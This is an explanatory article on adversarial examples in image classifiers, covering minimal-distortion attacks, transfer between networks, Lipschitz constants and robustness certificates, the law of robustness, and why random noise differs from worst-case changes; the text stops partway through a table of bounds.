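# Adversarial inputs that break assumed smoothness, invariance and robustness in neural networks

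## What neural networks were assumed to do near a known input

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model that classified the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. In the best-known cases, the model is a neural network, the input is a photograph, and a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

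Adversarial inputs are a security concern, but they can also be used to check assumptions about neural networks. People who build and use networks tend to assume that a network will give similar outputs for similar inputs, and that changes irrelevant to the task won't affect its output. An input, or a pair of inputs, that violates such an assumption is a counterexample. Adversarial examples are counterexamples found by deliberate search.

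### The basic terms, with one small image

An image of a "3" in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each a number between 0 (blank) and 1 (full ink). The image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. A classifier is a function that maps each point in this input space to a set of scores, here one for each of the ten digits, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Most networks end with a step called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 and that people read as probabilities.

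Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the loss small on a set of labelled images. For the "3", the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to "3". This loss is near zero when that probability is near 1, and large when it is near 0. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Test accuracy is the share of labelled images not used in training that the network classifies correctly.

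The gradient of the loss can also be calculated with respect to the image's 784 pixels, with the weights held fixed. It then gives the direction in which changing the image increases the loss fastest.

Such a search must limit how much the image can change, since redrawing a "3" can turn it into an "8". The perturbation set contains the changed images that the search may use. It is usually a norm ball, which contains all images within a distance epsilon of the original. Under the L2 norm, distance is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Under the L-infinity norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a ball of radius 0.1 lets all 784 pixels change by up to 0.1 at once.

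The labelling oracle decides whether the changed image is still a "3". The oracle is whatever determines the correct label for any input, which may be a panel of people, a rule or a known generating process. For handwriting, it is people. They can't check every image in a ball, so researchers choose an epsilon small enough that they feel safe keeping the original label.

### The assumption, and why test accuracy leaves it open

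Some researchers had argued that the many layers of a deep network let it generalise far from its training data, for instance to a familiar object photographed from a new angle. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) noted that this argument assumes that the network also generalises close to its training data, and they tested that assumption. It implies that there is some small radius ε such that, for a training input x and any change r shorter than ε, the network gives the correct class a high probability on x + r.

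It is reasonable to assume that a network's answer will stay the same near a known image, because imperceptible changes to a picture do not normally alter what it shows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) adds that many digital images keep only 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so there is no good reason for a classifier's output to change in response to differences below that precision. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images in four datasets and found that images from different classes lay farther apart than images from the same class, with exceptions such as duplicates that had different labels. A network could therefore, in principle, keep its answer constant around each known image and still classify the images correctly.

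High test accuracy is not evidence that a network gives the same answer throughout a small ball around a known input. Accuracy measures only the network's answers on a finite sample of images that people happened to produce. Almost every image in the ball around a test image has a faint, precise pattern laid over its pixels that no pen and scanner would produce, and the test set contains none of these images. Ordinary training does not require consistent answers within the ball either, as Goodfellow and his co-authors point out. They compared a network with good test results to a Potemkin village, convincing only from the usual viewpoints.

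*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a test accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% for a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly for every member of the perturbation set, here an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. Researchers can't try every member, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a measured value of 0% means that the true value is also 0%.

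### Searching for the nearest misclassified image

Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, that Szegedy's team wanted to visualise what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change.

Write f(x) for the network's answer on an image x with m pixels, and pick a wrong label l. The minimum-distortion problem is then:

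minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first condition secures the wrong answer and the second keeps every pixel within the legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they put a trade-off in its place:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss here uses the wrong label l, so lowering it pushes the image towards l, while c sets how much weight the distortion gets. They minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps each variable within fixed limits. Then they searched over c, since a high value leaves the label unchanged and a low value allows more distortion. The useful value is the one at which the label just flips. (They write that they looked for the smallest c that works, but in this formula the largest c that works gives the shortest r.) The method would give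 the exact answer if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss is not, so an even closer misclassified image may exist.

They ran the search on several small MNIST models and two large networks for photographs. One was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. The other was QuocNet, which has about a billion weights and learned without labels from some ten million YouTube images. For every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet classified all the altered photographs they display for it as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 over 64 randomly chosen examples.

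An MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, called 100-100-10, made no errors on its training images and 1.64% errors on test images. Adversarial distortions with an average root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, about 15 steps on a grey scale of 255, reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount, caused no errors at a standard deviation of 0.1, even though this is a larger change than the adversarial one. The size of the change therefore cannot explain the failures on its own. Its particular pattern also matters, and random noise almost never produces that pattern.

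The effect did not depend on hidden layers either. A plain linear classifier with a 7.4% test error fell to 0% accuracy at an average distortion of 0.062, nearly the same distortion as for the deeper network. An extreme penalty on large weights raised the required distortion to 0.14, but it also raised the test error to 20%.

### The same images against other networks

Adversarial examples could still have been an accident of a single training run or of the particular training images. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three networks. A and B learned from the first half and had different layer sizes. C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. They then made adversarial versions of the test images against A and gave them to all three networks.

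| Change to the test images | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Distortion built against A, 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| The same distortion amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |

The 5.9% error rate often cited as proof of transfer is modest by itself, less than four points above C's ordinary error rate. But the search made these distortions as small as it could, and there is no reason to expect a change that barely crosses A's boundary to cross C's too. Enlarging the distortions in the same direction raises C's error rate to 43%, while noise of the same size leaves it at 2.7%. Two networks with no training images in common are therefore vulnerable in some of the same directions, which overfitting to one training set cannot explain. The experiment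 covers small fully connected networks on an easy task, and transfer between other pairs of models was inconsistent. Examples built against the first 100-100-10 network did not raise the error rate of the heavily penalised linear classifier, which was 21.1% on those examples and 21.2% on the original images.

### A parallel discovery in security research

Researchers in computer security had already found similar inputs while studying how to evade detectors such as spam filters. From 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a message could get it past a linear filter and still leave it readable. Researchers still hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) removed much of that hope. It treated a detector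 as a score with a threshold, and used gradient descent to lower the score while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original.

Biggio and colleagues altered an MNIST image of a "3" so that a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, classified it as a "7", although it looked only faintly like one. They also attacked detectors that count keywords to identify malicious PDF files. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting the file, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade the linear detector almost every time. Attackers without access to the detector did nearly as well by training their own copy on 100 files. Biggio and colleagues also remarked that training hardly constrains a classifier's score in regions without training data, so its behavior there is largely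 accidental.

In the PDF work, the distance limit represented the attacker's effort, and the change did not have to be invisible. Biggio and Roli, who have a stake in the question of priority, call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal, because an attacker who can make larger changes will use them to make the wrong answer more confident. Minimal distortions suit the narrower question that Szegedy's team had asked, which is how far a known input is from the nearest misclassified one.

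### Rare, yet close to almost everything?

Szegedy and colleagues offered a conjecture about how a network can get over 98% of test images right when practically every one of them has a misclassified image beside it. Adversarial inputs might have extremely low probability, so that a test set rarely or never includes one, and yet be dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every test case. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur, and their experiments did not measure it.

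The comparison with the rationals now looks wrong. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong class clearly has the highest score at one image, it also has the highest score throughout some small region around that image. The rationals contain no such regions. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, moved an MNIST image steadily along an adversarial direction and found that the network gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches.

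Salvatore and colleagues sampled inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with a probability above 0.9. These inputs spread out in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. They infer that the set of such inputs for each class fills nearly all of input space. This inference is less secure than the measurement because it relies on a simplified geometric model and on correlations across 18 networks. The evidence since 2013 suggests that adversarial inputs are rare among the images people produce, but not that they are rare in input space.

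### Smoothness, robustness and invariance

Szegedy's team described their result both as a failure of smoothness and as misclassification under small changes. These are separate properties, and people often conflate them with a third.

Smoothness means that a small change to the input should produce only a small change in the network's output scores, regardless of the correct answer. It can be stated as a limit on the ratio of output change to input change, which Szegedy's team bounded for AlexNet layer by layer.

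A network is robust to perturbation if it gives the correct class for every input in a specified perturbation set. A claim of robustness is meaningless without that set. A network can be robust without being very smooth if its scores vary widely but the correct class, say "3", always scores highest. A smooth network may still not be robust if "3" scored only slightly above another class on the original input, since a small change in the scores could then change the answer.

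Invariance is about changes that do not matter to the task, however large they are in pixels. If a "3" moves one pixel to the right, every reader still sees a "3", but some pixels along the edges of the stroke go from blank to ink. That is a change of nearly 1 in the L-infinity norm, far outside the balls discussed above. Current models are still not fully invariant to everyday changes of this sort. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. The edits shifted the models' internal representations of the images enough to lower accuracy in tasks that rely on them.

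A sensitivity failure occurs when the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not, as in all of the 2013 examples. In an invariance failure, the correct answer changes but the model's stays the same. Robustness in a ball around an input does not prevent invariance failures, and it is little evidence that a network draws its category boundaries where people do.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, examined this last point with four networks trained to resist attack, the best of which scored 79.7% on clean ImageNet photographs and 62.3% under attack. They generated 1,008 images on which a pair of the networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks matched people's choices about half the time, but this was nearly guaranteed because only one network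 in each pair could match a person's choice. A better test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

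## Smoothness, Lipschitz constants and margins

The scores of a ReLU network are continuous everywhere, whatever its weights, so Szegedy and colleagues' description of the functions that deep networks learn as "fairly discontinuous" is not literally true of them. A function is continuous at an input if, for any tolerance, however small, all small enough changes to that input keep the output within that tolerance. A ReLU network, the most common kind, alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Both operations are continuous, and so is any chain of continuous functions.

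A classifier's labels can't vary continuously with its input. If a picture of a "3" fades gradually into a picture of an "8", the label has to jump somewhere along the way, because there is no label in between. Every classifier that uses more than one label has such jumps, and the assumption is that they lie far from the inputs people care about. The continuity of the scores doesn't support this assumption, because it sets no limit on how fast the scores can change.

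### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant is such a limit. For two inputs x and x′, divide the change in output by the change in input:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The global Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds for any pair of inputs. If it is 5, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most 5 times that distance. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs near a given input, so it is never larger than the global constant and can be far smaller. Both depend on the distance measure, which is the L2 norm here unless stated otherwise.

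For a function of one variable with a well-defined slope, the global Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. Some continuous functions, such as √x, have no finite constant because their slope grows without limit, in this case as x approaches 0. A ReLU network always has a finite global constant because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, so one of them is the steepest.

### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

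The margin is the gap between the score of the chosen class and the next highest score. The margin and a Lipschitz constant together give a distance that the input can move without changing the chosen class.

Suppose the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L and the network chooses class y with margin m. Add a change r to the image, and let v be the resulting change in the scores, whose length is at most L‖r‖. For some rival class j to overtake y, the score of y must fall or the score of j must rise, by at least m in total. For a v of fixed length, the gap closes fastest when the whole change goes equally into lowering y and raising j. Each of the two scores then moves by ‖v‖/√2, and the gap shrinks by √2·‖v‖. It therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖r‖, and the answer stays the same whenever

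‖r‖ < m / (√2·L)

With a margin m of 10 and a Lipschitz constant L of 5, the guaranteed radius is about 1.41. If L instead bounds the Lipschitz constant of each score separately, the score for y can fall by L‖r‖ while the score for j rises by L‖r‖, so the radius drops to m/(2L).

This is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation in a given set changes the model's answer. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used the relation between margins and Lipschitz constants to certify large networks with little computation. Conversely, by the same inequality, an adversarial example at distance r from an image with margin m proves that L is at least m/(√2·r).

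### The calculation for AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of AlexNet layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the matrix's largest singular value. The max(0, z) step never increases a difference, and neither does max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the layers' constants.

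Their bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. The product is about 793,000. A margin of 10 would guarantee a radius of 10/(1.414 × 793,000), or about 0.000009. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by one of its 255 steps moves the image by about 0.004, more than 400 times that radius, so the guarantee covers no 8-bit image other than the original.

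The product also leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, whose separate factor depends on their settings, so it isn't strictly a bound for the whole network.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the network's true constant, so a large product does not prove that anything is wrong, as Szegedy and colleagues point out. The true constant reaches the bound only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 100, but the true constant is 1 because the layers cancel out.

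In real networks, the product of the layer constants can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, trained a 20-layer network with 200 units per layer to predict Californian house prices. The network learned nothing and gave practically the same answer for every input, yet the product of its layer constants was 10^18. For AlexNet, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared pairs of ImageNet photographs and reports a ratio of output change to input change of only 0.0073. This figure is too low, because two photographs are usually far apart and the steepest change may lie between them. The upper bound for AlexNet is about a hundred million times larger. The two calculations may differ in weights and pixel scaling, but the true constant could be almost anywhere between them.

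Better computation can narrow the range only so far. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every such network. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks.

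### Why the constant alone does not settle robustness

Even if we knew a classifier's Lipschitz constant exactly, we could not tell from it alone whether the classifier is robust. Suppose the input is a single number x, and g(x) is the score of class A minus the score of class B, so the label is A wherever g is positive. The functions g(x) = 0.01x and g(x) = 1000x have very different Lipschitz constants but give the same label for every x. Multiplying the scores by 100,000 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 100,000, so the radius, which depends only on their ratio, stays the same.

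A smooth function with small margins can therefore fail. With g(x) = 0.01x, an input at x = 0.05 has a gap of only 0.0005, and moving it by slightly more than 0.05 changes its label.

A steep function with large margins can be safe. Let g equal −1 up to x = −0.001, rise in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.001, and stay there. Its slope in the middle is 1,000. If all the data of class B lie at or below −1 and all the data of class A at or above 1, an input must move by at least 1 before its label changes. The global constant guarantees a radius of only 0.001 for these inputs, which is at least a thousand times too small. The local constant guarantees a much larger radius, since g is flat within 0.999 of x = 1.

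*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an extreme example, a classifier that switches abruptly on the plane halfway between two training points. It has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet no perturbation smaller than half the distance between the points can change how either one is classified.

### Self-attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use dot-product self-attention, an operation whose slope has no upper limit. Its input is a sequence of N tokens, such as words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. Apart from some linear transformations, self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. The weight of token j in the average for token i depends on the dot product of their vectors, and a softmax makes the weights sum to 1.

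*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The weight of x_j in the output for x_i is then proportional to exp(a·x_i·x_j), where a is a learned number. If x_i is 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. If a is positive, raising x_i slightly from 0 shifts weight towards the larger numbers, which moves the average more when the numbers are more spread out. The output's rate of change at that point is 1/N plus a times the variance of the numbers, where N is the number of tokens, and the variance has no upper limit.

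For the sequence 0, s, −s with a = 1, the rate at the first token is (1 + 2s²)/3. It is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it keeps growing with s.

Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice because the set of real inputs is finite. That guarantees a finite constant, but not one small enough to be useful. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, the bounds grow with both the sequence length N and the size of the inputs. Kim and colleagues proposed a version of attention that computes the weights from squared distances instead of dot products and makes two of the weight matrices equal. Its global constant is at most of order √N·log N. All of these constants are based on distances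 between vectors, but somebody who edits a text replaces whole tokens, so measuring those changes requires a different notion of distance.

### Could an accurate classifier be smooth?

If images of different classes lay arbitrarily close together, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distance between images with different labels for each of the four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, and the radius that researchers usually allow in attacks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of ImageNet's classes.

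| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. In every row the distance is more than twice the attack radius, so balls of that radius around images of different classes don't overlap.

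If any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. It gives each class i the score dist(x, class i)/r, where dist is the distance from x to the nearest possible image of that class, and chooses the class with the lowest score. Moving x changes its distance to any set by at most the distance moved, so each score has Lipschitz constant 1/r. An image of class y scores 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. If the image moves by less than r, its score for y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the classifier still chooses y. This is the m/(2L) rule with margin m = 2 and Lipschitz constant L = 1/r.

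The proof is sound, but its classifier uses the distance to the set of all possible images of a class, so it already contains a labelling oracle. The table gives the smallest distances in finite samples, which more images could reduce but not increase. Still, the argument shows, at least for these datasets and these small radii, that class overlap is not what forces networks to choose between accuracy and robustness.

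The same study measured how smooth trained networks are. For each test image, it used a gradient search to look for the nearby image with the largest ratio of total score change to largest pixel change, then averaged the ratios. The CIFAR-10 results include ordinary training and three alternatives: gradient regularisation, which penalises steep gradients; adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training data; and TRADES, which penalises changes in the output within the ball.

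| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Estimated local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

Smoother networks are generally more robust, but smoothness doesn't fully explain robustness. A network trained with gradient regularisation and one trained adversarially had nearly the same Lipschitz constant, yet one was twice as accurate under attack as the other.

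The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was about 93% on its training images, some 50 points higher than on test images. Training had found a function that was robust around almost all the images it had seen, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced this gap for TRADES from 43 to 26 points and raised test accuracy under attack to 52.32%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) supports this with a proof that, even when a perfectly robust linear classifier exists, the number of examples needed to learn one can grow with the input dimension, while the number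 needed to learn an accurate one does not.

### The law of robustness

A robust classifier may also need more parameters than a merely accurate one. Solving n equations usually takes about n unknowns, so about n parameters should be enough to fit the labels of n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting the labels smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions.

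The theorem has three premises:

- **Well-behaved parameters.** A small change to the parameters changes the function only slightly, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- **Isoperimetry.** A function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the data. More exactly, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2c·L²)) for some constant c. Uniform points on a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this, as do suitably scaled Gaussian ones, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
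- **Noisy labels.** Even the best possible prediction from the inputs has a mean squared error of σ², which is greater than zero.

Under these premises, with high probability, every function in the class whose training error is at least δ below σ² satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ (δ/σ)·√(nd/p)

An error below σ² means that the function has memorised some of the noise, which requires it to be steep. To see why, suppose coin flips decide whether each label is +1 or −1, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry the function is nearly constant, so it can't be close to +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and close to −1 on another. For at least one of these values, the probability that the function takes it is only about exp(−d/L²), and the probability that the function fits all n examples is about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters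 contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

For a dataset the size of MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, a model with 60,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of order √784 = 28. Reducing the constant to order 1 would take about 47 million parameters. The bound is essentially the best possible at that size, because a model that places a smooth bump of the right height on each training point uses n(d+1) parameters and has a constant of order 1 when the points are well separated.

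Later work has tested how much each premise matters. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allowed any distribution on a bounded space and obtained a bound of only √(n/p), without the factor d that makes smooth fitting require so many parameters. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) weakens isoperimetry less drastically and also covers dependent samples and functions with several outputs. The limit on parameter size is necessary in general, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) shows that the limit is unnecessary for two-layer ReLU networks, up to one logarithmic factor. The original theorem is about squared error, but *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of order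 nd parameters for classifiers that are stable and accurate on their training data.

The noise premise is harder to remove. Without noise, the class might contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly. The theorem also does not apply to a model whose training stops once its error reaches σ².

The theorem also bounds only the global constant, the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit every training point while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A function with a large global constant can still be robust around the data, as the steep toy function shows, but a model with too few parameters can't get a useful certificate from that constant. Having enough parameters doesn't ensure smoothness either.

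Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with real networks, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In earlier experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising up to about 3 million. If the images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, nd is between 1 and 10 million, which is closer to these figures than the classical estimate of roughly n. For ImageNet, they suggested that robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. This estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they assumed to be about 1,000, though they also cited a published estimate of about 40. With 14 million images, 40 dimensions would require only 560 million parameters, and researchers had already trained networks that large without obtaining good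 robustness.

### From fitting the training data to robustness on new data

The law of robustness links training error to the Lipschitz constant, but users care about robustness on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to address it.

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L and a training error of σ² − δ. Moving a training input by up to ρ changes the output by at most Lρ, so the worst-case training error within that radius is at most (√(σ² − δ) + Lρ)². On new data the error is at least σ², because nobody can predict noise. The difference is a robust generalisation gap of at least

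σ² − (√(σ² − δ) + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25 and a training error of 0.16, this is positive whenever Lρ is below 0.1. A smooth function that has memorised noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is. More and colleagues then use the gap to bound L from below, because a class of functions can have a large gap only if it is rich enough to fit random labels.

Over the whole class, this gives a bound of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu and colleagues found for arbitrary data. This is very weak in high dimensions, since n^(1/d) is only about 1.01 for 60,000 images with 784 pixels. When the class is restricted to functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ, and for a fixed ρ it levels off as n grows. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so the work does not establish that larger networks generalise more robustly. It covers only squared error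 and includes no experiments.

### Measuring change at every scale

A single constant describes the worst ratio and gives no hint of the distance at which it occurs. The modulus of continuity keeps that information. For a distance t, it is the largest change in output between any two inputs at most t apart:

ω(f, t) = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over all pairs with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ t

The global Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ω(f, t)/t. On the interval from 0 to 1, √x has no Lipschitz constant, but its modulus is √t. The Lipschitz constant of tanh(x) is 1, which would allow its output to change by 200 between x = −100 and x = 100. The output actually changes by just under 2, and the modulus levels off near 2.

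Dölz and colleagues estimate the modulus from data, without access to the network's weights, by taking the maximum over pairs of sample inputs. They compare the resulting curve, which they call the discrete modulus of continuity, with the same curve for the labels. If each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, any two different labels are √2 apart. The labels' curve is therefore zero up to the separation distance, which is the distance between the closest two inputs of different classes, and √2 from there on. The network's curve should likewise stay low up to that distance and then rise. Well-trained three-layer networks on MNIST scored about 0.95 for how well their curves matched the labels' curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

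The Lipschitz estimate for AlexNet used about 1.55 million ImageNet photographs, compared with one another only within batches. It was 0.0077 with batches of 10 and 0.0106 with batches of 100 or 1,000. Such estimates approach the true value from below and can level off well short of it, so the agreement between the two larger batch sizes does not show that the estimate has converged. For an MNIST network, the estimate was 0.197 with two successive batch sizes but rose to 0.242 when all 70,000 images were compared.

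Their convergence theorem requires the samples to fill the input space. If every possible input lies within r/2 of a sample, the discrete modulus at any distance t of at least r is too low by at most 3·ω(f, r). Image datasets are far too sparse to fill the input space. There are about 10^236 ways to colour 784 pixels black or white, and even in a dataset containing all of them, the uniformly grey image would be 14 units from its nearest neighbour.

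The discrete modulus is zero for any t below the distance between the two closest distinct samples, whatever the network does between samples. Adversarial changes are usually much smaller than the distances between photographs, so the method gives almost no information at that scale. Dölz and colleagues ran no attacks, and it remains untested whether a network with a well-matched curve resists them better.

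## Random noise and worst-case changes in high dimensions

The MNIST network that Szegedy and colleagues attacked made no errors under Gaussian noise, although smaller adversarial distortions had reduced its accuracy to 0%. Noise tests and attacks measure different properties. A model's robustness to random noise is the probability that it still answers correctly after noise from a stated distribution changes its input. Worst-case robustness requires a correct answer for every member of the perturbation set, so a model can be right on 99.9999% of noisy inputs and still lack it. In high dimensions, models that do very well under random noise and very badly in the worst case are common.

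### The arithmetic of a linear score

Let g(x) = w·x + b be the score of the correct class minus the score of its only rival, so that the label changes when g falls below zero. Adding a change r to the input moves the score by

w·r = ‖w‖·‖r‖·cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and r. For a given length, the most damaging change points directly against w and lowers the score by ‖w‖·‖r‖.

A random change is nearly at right angles to w. If we rotate the axes so that w lies along the first one, cos θ is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's n coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/n. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√n. For a 32 by 32 colour image, n is 3,072 and a random direction typically moves the score 1/55 as far as the best direction does. For a 224 by 224 colour image, n is 150,528 and the fraction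 is 1/388. Half of all random directions move the score away from an error.

A random change is unlikely to cross the boundary unless it is many times longer than the shortest adversarial one. In high dimensions, √n·cos θ follows almost exactly a standard normal distribution. If the boundary is at distance ε, a random change of length kε crosses it with a probability of about Φ(−√n/k), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For n = 3,072, a random change ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one crosses the boundary about once in 66 million tries. At twenty times the length the probability is 0.28%, and at 55 times it is 16%.

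The same arithmetic can hold for real networks, whose boundaries are curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that random noise must be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial change whenever the boundary is flat enough. In the intermediate case, where an attacker searches for the worst change within m randomly chosen dimensions, the required length is √(n/m) times the minimum. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as the minimum. On four image networks, the measured lengths were within 10% of this prediction on average, even at 1% of the dimensions. The measurements didn't extend to single random directions, where the theorem requires the flattest boundary.

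### Accurate, resistant to noise and easy to attack

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple model in which a classifier is highly accurate and resists large random noise but is still easy to attack. The data for each of two classes lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier is the plane halfway between them. The data may be unevenly spread within each ball, but their density never exceeds A times the uniform density.

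With ε = 0.1, the balls overlap almost completely. In two dimensions the classifier would get about 44% of points wrong. In high dimensions it is nearly perfect, because almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. A typical point is only about 1/√n from the equator, which is 0.018 for n = 3,072, while the classifier's plane is 0.1 away. Sutton and colleagues proved three bounds:

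| Event | Probability is at most |
|---|---|
| The classifier gets a point wrong | ½·A·(1 − ε²)^(n/2) |
| No change of length δ can make it get the point wrong | ½·A·(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2) |
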